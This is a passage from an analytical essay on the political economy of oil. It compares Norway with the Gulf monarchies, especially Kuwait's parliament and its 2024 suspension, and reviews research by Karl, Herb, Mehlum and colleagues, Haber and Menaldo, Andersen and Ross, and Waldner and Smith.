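Oman fits the part of the argument about trouble. Rebels had been fighting in its southern province of Dhofar for five years when Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father in 1970 and began to spend oil money on roads, schools and clinics. Cammett and her co-authors also built a formal model, but it adds little evidence because they chose its assumptions to produce the results they had already argued for.

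Oil income does not guarantee this generosity. In Equatorial Guinea, oil income per head has approached Gulf levels, yet the ruling family has largely neglected the population. Herb (2017) finds in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that the usual theories do little to explain the difference.

### How Kuwait got a parliament after all

Kuwait held occasional elections in the 1940s and 1950s, but none of the elected bodies could restrain the ruling family. Abdullah al-Salim, who had presided over the 1938 council, became ruler in 1950 but did not seriously liberalise for eleven years. In 1962, sixteen years after oil exports began, he approved a constitution that gave an elected assembly real power.

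Crystal's work suggests that Kuwait's strong merchants explain its strong parliament. Herb tests this idea by comparing Kuwait with other Gulf ports. According to Lorimer's gazetteer, steamers in the early 1900s made 65 visits to Manama in Bahrain, 50 to Dubai and 34 to Kuwait, but none to Doha or Abu Dhabi. The three busy ports all had sizeable merchant classes and movements for a council in 1938, but only Kuwait ended up with a strong parliament.

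Steamer visits measure the size of a merchant class better than its influence. Herb notes that most of Kuwait's merchants came from the Arab clans that had founded the town alongside the al-Sabah, whereas Dubai's included many families of Persian origin. This might have given Kuwait's merchants more support from other residents. He doubts that the difference was large enough to matter, but calls it a good starting point for defending the merchant explanation.

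Herb also rejects the political scientist Sean Yom's theory that Kuwait's broad governing coalition originated in the crisis of the 1930s. He argues that the crisis left the merchants shut out of government and the ruling family in charge for two more decades.

Herb explains Kuwait's elected parliament by the threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent on 19 June 1961, and within a week the Iraqi prime minister claimed it as Iraqi territory. The Soviet Union then blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. Kuwait's enemies saw it as a family with an oilfield and British protection. An elected parliament would make it look more like a nation and make it easier for Egypt and other Arab governments to defend a monarchy.

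In July 1961 Kuwait's ruler, who now called himself emir, sent a delegation around the Arab capitals to show that Kuwaitis supported him. On its return the delegation recommended letting citizens take part in government. Its members wrote that by doing so "we take away a weapon that is often used against us". The emir began preparing elections to a constitutional convention the next month. Country Studies, a reference series from the US Library of Congress, also names the Iraqi threat as a motive and adds that the drafters knew of the 1938 precedent.

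The emir's son Sheikh Saad and four members of the merchant elite drafted the constitution. They agreed that a majority of the assembly's elected members could remove a minister, but Saad then tried to raise the requirement to two thirds. Another drafter appealed to the emir, who sided with the committee against his son.

Suppose 50 elected members vote on whether to remove a minister. Under the majority rule, 26 can remove him, so the government needs 25 votes to keep him. Under Saad's rule it would have needed only 17, which a government with jobs and contracts to hand out can often get.

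### Three closures

Iraq dropped its objection to Kuwait's independence after a coup in 1963, and Abdullah al-Salim died in 1965. The ruling family then began to turn against the constitution. In 1967 the interior ministry rigged the election in at least one district. The emir closed the assembly in 1976. He reopened it in 1981, hoping the new members would agree to reduce its powers, but they did not.

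In 1985 the opposition won a majority, forced one minister out and started to question several others. The emir closed the assembly again in 1986. In 1990 he replaced it with a National Council that had few powers. Iraq invaded that August, and the exiled ruling family needed its citizens' support. At a meeting in Saudi Arabia, opposition leaders offered that support in return for a promise to restore the assembly. It reopened in 1992.

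In 2016, Herb thought Kuwait's assembly was firmly established. Politicians owed their careers to it, and many Kuwaitis took pride in it when they compared themselves with their neighbours. He argued that freedoms are harder to take away once people are used to them. In 2020 EGIC, a research centre on Europe and the Gulf, suggested that Kuwaiti democracy might be entering a period of stability, because that year's election would be the first since 2003 not to follow a dissolution.

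Kuwaitis voted in three more elections by April 2024, during a long dispute between the assembly and the government. In May, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who had been in power for five months, dissolved the newly elected assembly before it had met and suspended parts of the constitution.

The suspension of Kuwait's assembly in 2024 casts more doubt on Herb's account of why the assembly lasted than on his explanation of why it was created. The ruling family accepted checks when it needed support against Iraq, and in 2024 it had no such need. But the Iraqi threat had receded after Saddam Hussein's fall in 2003, and the assembly remained for another two decades, so the loss of that threat cannot by itself explain the timing of the suspension.

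The change soon affected public finances. For years the assembly had held up a law allowing the government to borrow. In March 2025 the emir issued one by decree, with a ceiling of 30 billion dinars (nearly $100 billion). Some economists had long wanted this law because Kuwait had been draining its cash reserves. Kuwaitis who opposed it no longer had elected deputies who could block it.

The courts have not reversed the closure. Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel of the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the law suspending the assembly's internal rules.

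In August the emir changed who may vote if elections return. The Straits Times' *Kuwait strips naturalised citizens of voting rights* reports that naturalised citizens could previously vote after 30 years. A decree now permanently bars them from voting, and also bars them from standing for or sitting in any parliamentary body. Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) identifies the measure as Decree-Law 79 of 2026.

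In November, Kuwait marked the constitution's 64th anniversary. Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) called the document the social contract between the ruler and the people.

### Who holds which powers

The table shows the formal position in late 2026, with Kuwait's earlier rules for comparison. The rules on confidence votes in Kuwait and Bahrain come from Herb, and the rest comes from constitutions and public records.

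| | Who passes the budget | Who can remove a minister | Who controls the main state fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | The king, by decree; an appointed council advises | The king | The crown prince chairs the Public Investment Fund |
| UAE | The federal cabinet and the seven rulers; the Federal National Council comments | The president | Abu Dhabi's ruling family leads the emirate's funds |
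| Qatar | The Shura Council approves it, but the emir appoints all its members | The emir; on paper, also two thirds of the council | The emir appoints the board |
| Oman | The sultan, by decree; a partly elected council comments | The sultan | The sultan's government |
| Bahrain | An elected and an appointed chamber, with the king's approval | The king; also two thirds of the elected chamber | The government appoints the board |
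| Kuwait, before May 2024 | The National Assembly, with the emir's approval | The emir; also a majority of elected members | The finance minister chairs the board, and the assembly received confidential reports |
| Kuwait, since May 2024 | The emir and his cabinet, by decree | The emir | The finance minister chairs the board, with no assembly to inspect it |

In Norway a simple majority of the Storting holds all three powers.

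By 2016, Herb reports, Kuwait's assembly had never won a confidence vote against a minister, but the power to hold one still mattered, because several ministers had resigned when they expected to lose. Bahrain's elected chamber needs a two-thirds majority to win such a vote, the threshold Sheikh Saad had wanted for Kuwait. Bahrain's government also runs elections in a way that keeps the country's Shia majority from winning most of the seats.

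Qatar's entry differs from Herb's comparison, which lists confidence votes only for Kuwait and Bahrain. Qatar's 2004 constitution also provides for one, but when Herb wrote, Qatar had not yet elected the council that was supposed to hold it. Qataris voted for two thirds of that council's members in 2021. The election law excluded many members of a large tribe, which led to protests.

The emir later argued that electoral contests between families and tribes endangered national unity. In a November 2024 referendum, about 91 percent of voters approved ending the elections, according to the official count. Qatar allows no political parties that could have campaigned against the change, so the result is weak evidence of what citizens would have chosen after an open debate.

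Herb also thought that a succession in Oman might bring a political opening, because Sultan Qaboos kept his relatives further from power than other Gulf rulers did. Haitham succeeded Qaboos in 2020, and a new basic law the following year made Haitham's eldest son heir. The elected chamber gained no control over the budget.

The column on funds also shows that it is easier to set up a savings fund than to supervise one. Kuwait has had a state investment fund since 1953, long before Norway, and the fund has built up great wealth. But Kuwaiti law bars people who work for the fund from disclosing information about its holdings without permission, so even before 2024 most citizens could not check how their savings were doing.

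### Kuwait beside the UAE

Herb uses Kuwait and the UAE to ask what a parliament changes in a very rich oil state. Both have far more oil income per citizen than Norway. Both governments can afford to employ most citizens who finish school or college, at wages that support a comfortable life. Private firms bring in cheaper workers from abroad.

These workers rarely become citizens. In a state that pays for benefits with oil money instead of taxes, each new citizen takes a share of a limited sum. Foreigners therefore make up 88 percent of the UAE's population by Herb's figures, and a somewhat smaller share of Kuwait's.

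Suppose a developer wants to build a port that will employ 10,000 people. In Norway the port would provide jobs for voters and taxes for their schools. In Kuwait most of the workers would be foreigners and the state would collect little tax, so a voter with a government job would have no strong reason to support the port and more reason to vote for a deputy who promises higher public salaries. Herb argues that Kuwait's assembly pushed policy in this direction, which slowed the development of the private sector.

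UAE citizens had no comparable way to object. The ruling families and other large investors brought in huge numbers of foreign workers and favoured policies that raised the value of their property. The UAE's economy is now much more diverse than Kuwait's, and other Gulf governments can cite it when they argue that parliaments hold back development.

That argument treats Kuwait's assembly as a full parliament. The assembly could block laws and threaten ministers but could not form a government, so its members could reject unpopular measures without having to produce a workable budget. In Norway, parties that spend too much may have to deal with the consequences in government. Norwegian voters also depend on the private sector for most of their jobs, and in Herb's figures Norway's public sector employs a smaller share of workers than Denmark's. A parliament whose voters paid taxes and worked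 for private firms would face different pressures from Kuwait's.

The comparison also leaves out most of the people who live in these countries. Herb points out that an assembly like Kuwait's would represent only about a tenth of the UAE's population, and that its members would have little reason to protect the foreigners the non-oil economy depends on. Delaying such an assembly makes this problem worse, because the citizens' share of the population keeps shrinking. The problem is smaller in Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are still a majority.

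By late 2026 Kuwait's formal institutions had become more like the UAE's. The UAE still lets a selected group of citizens, about 400,000 at the last vote in 2023, choose half of the Federal National Council. The council can comment on federal laws but not block them. The next vote is due in 2027. Kuwait's suspension of parliament could last until 2028, and the emir has reduced the number of people who could vote after it ends.

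Kuwait's campaign to revoke citizenship shows how this can affect individuals. The Straits Times reports that those affected include women who became Kuwaiti by marriage as far back as 1987. The government has said that these women will keep their social benefits, but they cannot vote, and Kuwait has no assembly that could hold the government to its promise.

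## The case that earlier institutions decide the outcome

Norway had a strong parliament before it had oil, while most of the Gulf's rulers began receiving oil money without one. The American political scientist Terry Lynn Karl made the best-known argument that this order mattered. Two groups of economists have also built models of how institutions could change the effects of a windfall.

### Oil money and the state it meets

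In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), Karl asks why countries as different as Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia made such similar choices after the oil price jumped in 1973. Her answer starts with how a state gets its money. A government that taxes its own people has to build offices to assess and collect those taxes, while one that lives on payments from a few oil companies can put off most of that work.

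In all of these countries except Indonesia, oil came to dominate the economy while the modern state was still taking shape. Karl (1999), in *The Perils of the Petro-State*, describes an initial bargain between foreign companies, which wanted a single authority to deal with, and local rulers, who wanted money to secure their own support. This concentrated power in few hands and replaced taxes with oil payments. As the payments grew, they strengthened those already in power and the businessmen who depended on them, giving both groups reason to resist reform. Oil money therefore reinforces the kind of state that exists when it arrives.

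The Gulf concessions of the 1930s fit this account well. The rest of Karl's argument fits the Gulf less well, because she exempts the thinly populated Arab oil states from the political breakdowns she describes elsewhere. Their institutions became entrenched as stable monarchies.

Karl expects a different result where a country has built its state before the oil comes, and Norway is her example. At first its government behaved much like those of other oil exporters. Public spending rose by 17 percent in 1976, real wages rose by about a quarter between 1974 and 1977, and ministers gave large subsidies to farming, shipping and manufacturing. But Norway's civil service dated back to at least 1680 and recruited on merit, and politicians who tried to interfere with it could expect criticism in the Storting and the press. Karl calls corruption there "simply nonexistent", which is probably an exaggeration.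 Norway also had many sources of tax revenue besides oil, and it adjusted fairly quickly. The only political damage was that the Labour Party lost its long dominance.

Two of her other cases show which institutions she has in mind. Venezuela overspent even though it was an elected democracy when the 1973 boom arrived. Its oil industry had grown up under a dictator half a century earlier, and the state had come to depend on it. Indonesia, a dictatorship, handled the boom better than the other four countries. Until 1968 oil companies paid only about a tenth of the state's revenue, and President Suharto's economic advisers had adopted a balanced-budget rule before the boom. Luck also helped, because the debts of the state oil company, Pertamina, reached about a third of the country's yearly output in 1975, and repaying them used up money that the government might otherwise have spent.

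Karl's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the institutions-first one. A capable state that also collects non-oil taxes can limit the damage from an oil boom, even if it is not a democracy.

### Producing and grabbing

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), use a model of people choosing how to make a living to work out how good institutions must be to keep a given amount of oil from lowering national income.

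A country has N entrepreneurs and a resource rent, R. Each entrepreneur either produces, by running a modern firm, or grabs, by spending all his time trying to get hold of the rent. A grabber might lobby for an import monopoly, bribe an official or lead a militia. Producers can receive some of the rent too, and the parameter λ (lambda) is the amount each producer gets for every 1 that a grabber gets. Grabbers take all the rent if λ is 0. If λ is 1, everyone gets the same share, so nobody gains by giving up a firm to grab.

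Call each grabber's share g. With n producers, the shares have to add up to the whole rent:

g × (N − n) + λg × n = R, so g = R / (N − n + λn)

A producer earns λg plus the firm's profit, π. Now suppose everyone produces. Each entrepreneur earns π + R/N, while one who switched to grabbing would get about R/(λN). Nobody switches if

π + R/N ≥ R/(λN)

Multiplying both sides by N and rearranging gives

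λ ≥ R / (R + Nπ)

The right-hand side is the threshold. In a country whose institutions are at or above it, everyone produces, and each extra unit of rent adds one unit to national income. In a country below it, entrepreneurs leave their firms until grabbing and producing pay the same. The threshold rises with R, so a larger windfall requires better institutions to keep everyone producing.

The model has one more ingredient. Firms' profits become other people's spending, so each firm earns more when more entrepreneurs produce.

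### The same windfall in two countries

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 entrepreneurs and a rent of 50. We leave out workers' wages, which are the same in both countries and never change. Each firm earns a profit of 2 when all 100 entrepreneurs produce, and profit falls steadily as fewer produce, reaching 1.8 when 75 do. λ is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. The threshold is 50 / (50 + 200), or 0.2, so B only just meets it. Everyone produces in both countries, and each country has an income of 250.

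Then the oil price rises, which raises the rent to 90 and the threshold to 90 / 290, or 0.31. In A, an entrepreneur who became the only grabber would get 1.8, less than the 2.9 he earns as a producer, so he keeps producing. In B, the only grabber would get 4.5, so entrepreneurs leave their firms until 25 have become grabbers. Each grabber then gets 90 / (25 + 15), or 2.25, and each producer gets the same amount, with 1.8 from the firm and 0.45 from the rent.

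| After the windfall | Country A (λ = 0.5) | Country B (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 100 | 75 |
| Grabbers | 0 | 25 |
| Total profit from production | 200 | 135 |
| Rent | 90 | 90 |
| **Income (250 before the windfall)** | **290** | **225** |

B has gained 40 in rent and lost 65 in production. The 25 entrepreneurs who left account for 50 of the lost production, and the other 75 firms lost 15 between them because they had fewer customers. Without the loss of customers, B's income would have stayed at 250, with grabbing using up the whole windfall. In the model, therefore, a windfall can make a country poorer only because firms depend on each other for customers.

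The threshold also depends on how profitable the rest of the economy is. If a firm in B earned 4 when everyone produced, the threshold after the windfall would be 90 / 490, or 0.18, and B's institutions would be good enough. Norway was already an industrial country when it found oil, so under this model its industry may have mattered as well as its parliament.

### What the growth figures show

To test the idea, Mehlum and colleagues used data on 87 countries that the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner had assembled. The outcome was average growth in income per head from 1965 to 1990. They measured resource wealth by primary exports, such as crops, fuels and minerals, as a share of national income in 1970, and scored institutions on an index from 0 to 1. They controlled for starting income, investment and openness to trade.

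Sachs and Warner had estimated one average effect of resources for all countries. Mehlum and colleagues added an interaction term, which is resource wealth multiplied by institutional quality, so that the effect could differ from one country to another. They found:

effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

Nigeria scores 0.31 on the index. At that score, the estimate implies that growth would slow by almost one percentage point a year if primary exports rose by 10 percentage points as a share of national income. At Norway's score of 0.96, the same increase would raise growth by only 0.04 of a percentage point. The estimated effect becomes positive above a score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries exceed. These results fit the claim that good institutions prevent the harm, but they provide little evidence that resources made well-governed countries grow faster.

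The pattern is stronger for minerals alone, which fits the model because minerals are easier to grab than farmland. The effect of minerals on growth turns positive at a score of about 0.60, and at Norway's score a further 10 percent of national income from minerals is associated with about one percentage point more growth a year. The result is weaker without the African countries. The interaction term keeps its sign among the remaining 59 countries but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

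All of the countries above the 0.93 line were rich and industrial, so it is hard to separate the effect of good institutions from that of everything else they had in common. The timing is also a problem for a claim about *earlier* institutions. Mehlum and colleagues repeat the test with a simpler measure, a rule-of-law score from 1982, nearly a decade after the first oil boom. By then oil money could already have improved or damaged a country's courts.

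### Buying support with jobs

The model of producers and grabbers has no government. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005), in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, model a politician who controls the oil and wants to stay in office. He decides how much oil to sell before the next election and how many public jobs to hand out.

Voters in this model don't believe promises of cash, because a politician would rather keep the money once he has won. Jobs work better because the incumbent can give them out before the election. He cares somewhat about his own group, so he will keep its members employed if he wins, while his rival would dismiss them. This gives members a reason to vote for him.

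Suppose another term in office is worth 100 to an incumbent, and that creating 1,000 extra jobs would raise his chance of winning by two percentage points but cost him 3. The expected gain is 2, so he does not create them. If a lasting rise in the oil price makes the next term worth 200, the expected gain rises to 4, so he does. These workers would have produced more in private firms, so the country loses output and may end up poorer overall. A brief price spike reduces hiring, because he sells more oil at once and leaves less for the next term.

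Robinson and colleagues then replace the elected politician with a dictator who needs the support of a smaller group. Each extra job adds as much to the dictator's chance of staying in power as it does to the elected politician's. In this model, elections alone therefore do not prevent the resource curse, but a rule requiring officials to hire on merit would, because rulers could no longer use jobs to win support.

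The economists illustrate the argument with cases from both kinds of government. In 1985, when copper-rich Zambia was a one-party state, the ruling party filled more than 40,000 local posts in the capital alone. In Trinidad and Tobago, a parliamentary democracy, the public wage bill almost doubled between 1981 and 1982, after the second oil boom. These cases fit the model, but they do not show how many of the new employees got their jobs in return for political support.

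The model also treats public employees as producing nothing, which would be a poor description of Norway. Mehlum and colleagues (2011) report that the share of Norwegian women who were in the labour force rose from under 40 percent to nearly 80 percent over about half a century. Public child care and elderly care helped make this possible, so some public jobs allowed other people to work.

Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2014) acknowledged an error in one of the original model's utility functions, which are formulas for what each person wants. Their note, also titled *Political foundations of the resource curse*, offered a simpler model that produces the same results.

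### How earlier checks could bind a government

Neither model describes a parliament, a union or an audit office. To apply the models to Norway and the Gulf, we need to ask how such bodies could check a government that suddenly has more money. The table lists four kinds of check and how far each model includes them.

| Check in place before the windfall | How it could bind | Producers and grabbers | Public jobs |
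|---|---|---|---|
| Organised parties and unions | They can block a budget, strike or bring down ministers | Absent | Voters and two rival politicians, but no organisations |
| Auditors | They make it riskier to take public money | Only as part of λ | Absent |
| A tax system kept in use | The government still needs people who could resist paying | Absent | Absent, because the economists set taxes at zero for simplicity |
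| Rules that are costly to repeal | A ruler who breaks them loses votes, allies or credit | λ is fixed, so nobody can repeal anything | Merit hiring, if someone imposes it from outside |

Parties and unions have the clearest link to how a country shares its income. Norway's many parties made it hard for a small group to take the rent. Mehlum and colleagues argue that the majority also had a reason to prefer public services to tax cuts, which would have favoured the rich. Norwegians pay high petrol prices and have good public health care. The three economists observe that politicians in many less democratic oil states offer influential groups cheap petrol but fail to provide adequate health care.

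Auditors depend on others to act on their findings. A report on missing oil money is of little use if it goes to the ruler who took the money. In Norway, auditors report to the Storting, which can remove ministers.

Taxes work more slowly. A government that keeps its tax offices running can raise other revenue when the oil price falls, and it continues to have a reason to listen to taxpayers. Karl emphasizes this difference, but neither group of economists models it, so their results are not evidence for or against the tax argument.

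The legal form of a rule seems to matter less than who would punish a government for breaking it. Rival parties in Norway have kept the spending guideline since 2001 even though it is not a law, while Kuwait's emir suspended parts of the country's written constitution.

### Growth is not power

The first model explains national income and leaves out how rulers and citizens divide power. The index used to test it averages scores for the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk that the state seizes property and the risk that it breaks contracts. It does not measure democracy, so an absolute ruler who employed honest officials and left investors alone could score well. Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, scores 0.86, and Hong Kong, then a British colony, scores 0.80. India, the world's largest democracy, scores 0.58.

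None of the Gulf monarchies is among the 87 countries, so the regression does not test them. But Robinson and colleagues cite a list of developing countries that escaped the resource curse, which includes Oman along with Botswana, Chile, Malaysia and Thailand. Oman could escape slow growth while its sultan kept absolute power.

Singapore and Oman show that a country can protect business well without giving voters much power. A defender of the institutions-first claim could still argue that the courts and auditors that stop a businessman from grabbing wealth will also stop a ruler, but this is an extra assumption. It is plausible for Norway, where the Storting could restrain both the oil companies and the cabinet.

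The jobs model deals more directly with political power. In it, a lasting windfall makes a leader harder to remove unless something stops him from trading jobs for support. This gives some theoretical backing to the claim that earlier institutions decide the outcome, because a country that already recruits its officials on merit denies its leaders one way of using oil money to stay in office.

### When the windfall changes the institutions

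Both models treat institutions as fixed. In the worked example, nobody in country B can use the extra rent to weaken the courts, though a real ruler might well try. If grabbers in B lowered λ from 0.2 to 0.1, only about 57 entrepreneurs would keep producing, and income would fall to about 184 instead of 225. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) discuss this possibility in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* and call it a double resource curse.

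Country A's institutions could get worse without any change in its growth figures. If its λ fell from 0.5 to 0.35, it would still be above the threshold, so no entrepreneurs would leave production and income would stay at 290. By the same reasoning, strong growth in an oil-rich democracy is not evidence that its checks are intact.

In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum and colleagues concede in a footnote that politicians may have a motive to destroy institutions in order to take the rent, but they reply that resource wealth and institutional quality are only weakly correlated across countries. The weak correlation makes it unlikely that resource wealth badly damages institutions everywhere, but it could also arise if oil weakens institutions in some countries and strengthens them in others.

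Robinson and colleagues briefly consider whether politicians would prefer democracy or dictatorship. In their model, this depends on how much people dislike unelected rulers, how similar their political views are, and how many supporters a dictator needs. It does not depend on the size of the windfall, so more oil never gives a politician in the model a reason to abolish elections. This is a serious gap for the institutions-first claim, which is true only if checks on politicians hold when oil does give them that reason.

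Karl accepts that oil can change institutions, and she offers Norway as evidence that old ones can withstand it. But Norway is one rich country, which she followed for about two decades after its oil boom began. To learn how often democratic checks survive a windfall, researchers have to follow many democracies through one and count how many stop holding elections.

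## The case that the order of arrival is not the cause

The comparison of Norway with the Gulf monarchies supports the institutions-first claim only if oil changed the politics of at least one side. Norway would almost certainly have stayed democratic without oil, as Sweden and Denmark did with little or none. If the Gulf monarchies would also have stayed autocratic without it, then oil made both sides rich without changing their politics, and the order of events does not explain why their politics differ.

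### The Gulf without oil

In his 2005 article *No Representation without Taxation?*, Michael Herb estimated how democratic oil states would be if they had never developed their oil. Most of them would have been poorer. Because richer countries tend to be more democratic, comparing autocratic oil states with other rich countries makes it look as if something has kept them from becoming democratic.

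In an invented example with democracy scores from 0 to 100, an oil state has an income of $20,000 per person and scores 30. Without oil, its income would have been only $5,000 per person. Countries at that level typically score 35, so by this comparison oil lowered the state's score by 5 points. Comparing it instead with countries that have incomes of $20,000 per person, which typically score 70, makes oil seem to have lowered its score by 40 points.

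Herb made this kind of calculation for resource-dependent countries and found that the net harm to democracy was negligible, according to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008). He also found that the Middle East and North Africa had the lowest democracy scores in the world, even in its countries without oil. He therefore attributed much of the gap to the influence of neighbouring countries, according to *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent, 2016).

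The result depends heavily on the income each country would have had without oil, since it might have developed another industry instead. If the oil state in the example would have reached $10,000 a head, and countries at that level score 50, oil lowered its score by 20 points. A low income without oil is plausible for the Gulf of the 1930s, because the pearl trade had collapsed and little else was ready to replace it.

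### Each country before and after

Herb's method still compares countries with one another. Haber and Menaldo object that such comparisons assume Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. They compare each country with its own past instead.

Comparing a country before and after it finds oil works well for a democracy, since we can see whether it stays democratic. It works less well for a country that was autocratic both before and after, because that country might have become democratic without oil. Haber and Menaldo compare such a country with others in its region that do not depend on resources, or with one close match. They match Venezuela with Colombia, which belonged to the same state until 1830. Both countries were poor, racially divided and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917, and Colombia's later oil exports were small. If the two then developed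 in much the same way politically, oil cannot have mattered much. Both returned to elected government in 1958, which is consistent with oil having had little effect, although Venezuela has since lost its democracy and Colombia has not.

In a 2011 paper using data from 1800 to 2006, Haber and Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. For 18 countries, they used budget records to calculate the share of government revenue from oil, gas or minerals in each year since independence. For a larger group, they used resource income per head.

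The 18 countries are a poor test for the Gulf. The *Appendices to "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?"* (Haber and Menaldo, 2010) list only countries whose democracy score changed at some point. The list includes Norway, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, but not Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE. If oil works by preventing change, a test should include countries whose scores never changed.

Comparing the Gulf with its neighbours is more informative. Few Arab countries with little or no oil have ever been democracies. Tunisia probably came closest, between 2011 and 2021. But some of these neighbours received oil money indirectly. Jordan got some of its foreign aid from the oil states, so it is not a clear example of a monarchy without oil money.

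Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave tried to build better comparisons in a 2014 article that Herb discusses. They compared each of seven countries that became oil states after the 1973 price jump with a "synthetic" counterpart, a weighted average of other countries that had resembled it beforehand. Algeria behaved as the resource curse theory predicts, but Ecuador and Nigeria fit the theory less well. Liou and Musgrave concluded that similar countries had reacted differently to the same shock.

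### When governments took over the oil

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis and found that the result depends on the period. No country produced any oil before 1860. Mexico, in 1918, was the first to produce $100 worth per person, a modest oil industry by today's standards, and only four countries had reached that level by 1949. Outside the West, foreign companies kept most of the rent until governments took control of it in the 1960s and 1970s, with nationalisations peaking between 1973 and 1976. Haber and Menaldo's data therefore combine about 175 years in which governments typically received little of the rent with about 30 in which they received most of it.

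From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 worth per person. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, the difference was five times. They also found a strong effect of oil after 1980 when they compared each country with itself and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. Replacing 1980 with any dividing year between 1982 and 1990 made no important difference.

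They also objected to Haber and Menaldo's judgment that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had either gained politically or felt no effect, which rested on most of them growing more democratic over time. If the oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a democracy scale while all other countries rise from 20 to 50, oil may have kept each oil state 20 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though all of them became more democratic.

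That calculation needs the right comparison group, however. Many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and a Gulf monarchy without oil would probably not have become democratic as Poland did. Six of the 11 countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person in 1970 were Gulf monarchies: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The fivefold gap may therefore partly reflect other differences between the Gulf and the rest of the world.

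Blanco and colleagues tested the finding again with 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008. They allowed the effect of oil to differ between countries and separated lasting effects from yearly fluctuations. They found no reliable long-run effect on any of three democracy measures, even after 1980. But they left out Norway because it was fully democratic throughout, and they left Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE out of the tests using the most common measure because their scores on it never changed. The result weakens the case for a general oil curse but cannot explain why Norway and the Gulf differ.

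If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, Kuwait had a check in place before its largest windfall, but the check failed. The National Assembly was already 12 years old when the government completed its takeover of the Kuwait Oil Company in 1975. The emir closed the assembly the following year.

Trinidad and Tobago, like Kuwait, had oil long before it had a strong elected body, and both countries had one when prices jumped in 1973. Trinidad had produced oil for half a century as a British colony before it became independent in 1962 with a parliament that chose the government. Its democracy survived the boom. Trinidad's parliament could replace the whole government, while Kuwait's could remove only individual ministers. This may explain the different outcomes, though Trinidad also had no ruling family to close its parliament.

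### Which small states survived

Waldner and Smith, who wrote *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also question whether the small Gulf monarchies should count as separate cases. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020), they argue that most exist as countries only because Britain wanted their oil.

Waldner and Smith conclude that without Britain, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the emirates that became the UAE would probably be Saudi provinces. One British official wrote in the mid-1920s that the Saudi ruler "could eat up Qatar in a week". In October 1920 Saudi forces defeated a Kuwaiti force at Jahra, then withdrew after Britain sent warplanes, warships and marines. Britain had refused to help its local allies in the 1830s, when an earlier Saudi state spread along the same coast. Waldner and Smith attribute the change to the Royal Navy's need for oil. From 1913 Britain made the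 Gulf rulers promise to give oil concessions only to people it approved.

Britain also protected the ruling families from their own relatives and subjects. In the 1920s its agents ended violent succession struggles, and in Bahrain they forced a ruler to abdicate in favour of his son. British administrators later ran new police forces, courts and tax offices in several of the principalities. Waldner and Smith believe this support made the monarchies durable decades before they earned much from oil.

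These events could mislead anyone who compares countries today. In a hypothetical group of ten small principalities, every ruling family is likely to stay in power. A foreign navy protects the five that may have oil, and a larger neighbour absorbs the other five. A researcher who later lists the world's countries will find five small autocracies with oil and none without it. Oil and lasting autocracy will seem linked, even though oil had no effect on how secure the families were. Statisticians call this *survivorship bias*, an error that comes from seeing only the cases that lasted.

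To correct for it, Waldner and Smith analysed how long autocratic governments lasted between 1955 and 2010, first using the actual countries and then merging the five small Gulf states into Saudi Arabia. In the actual data, autocracies with more oil were less likely to fall. In the merged data, the estimated effect almost vanished when they measured oil as a share of national income, but shrank by only about a third when they measured it per head. Three of the four estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They call the remaining effect negligible, which seems too strong for the per-head measure, where about two thirds of the effect remains.

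Waldner and Smith also looked for other places where oil had decided which states survived. Oil alone was not enough to make a state of Muhammarah, a district at the head of the Gulf. Its sheikh asked for independence under British protection, but Britain refused because it recognised Persia's claim to the district and wanted a strong Persia as a buffer against Russia. Britain also let the Saudis take the Hijaz, the kingdom that contained Mecca. Waldner and Smith think its ruler had become an unreliable ally, but they cannot rule out that Britain lost interest because the Hijaz had no oil. Mukoyama's *Colonial origins of the resource curse* makes a similar argument about Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on Borneo. Waldner and Smith doubt the evidence for Brunei is sufficient, but another such case would strengthen their claim.

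Kuwait fits this account less neatly. Britain's 1899 treaty with Kuwait was about the sea route to India, not Gulf oil. Independence also gave Kuwaitis the National Assembly of 1963, which could not have existed in a Saudi province.

A more serious problem is that, in Waldner and Smith's own account, oil helped keep the Gulf autocratic, though through British protection rather than revenue. Britain wanted the oil, so it protected the families who could grant rights to it, which made them harder to remove. Waldner and Smith reply that no existing theory of the resource curse works this way. That is a reasonable defence of their statistics, but it doesn't show that citizens would have had the same political prospects without oil.

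Even so, their argument should lower our confidence in the comparison, because five small monarchies that shared a protector, a threatening neighbour and a way of organising government are not five independent pieces of evidence.

### Weak states and dependence on oil

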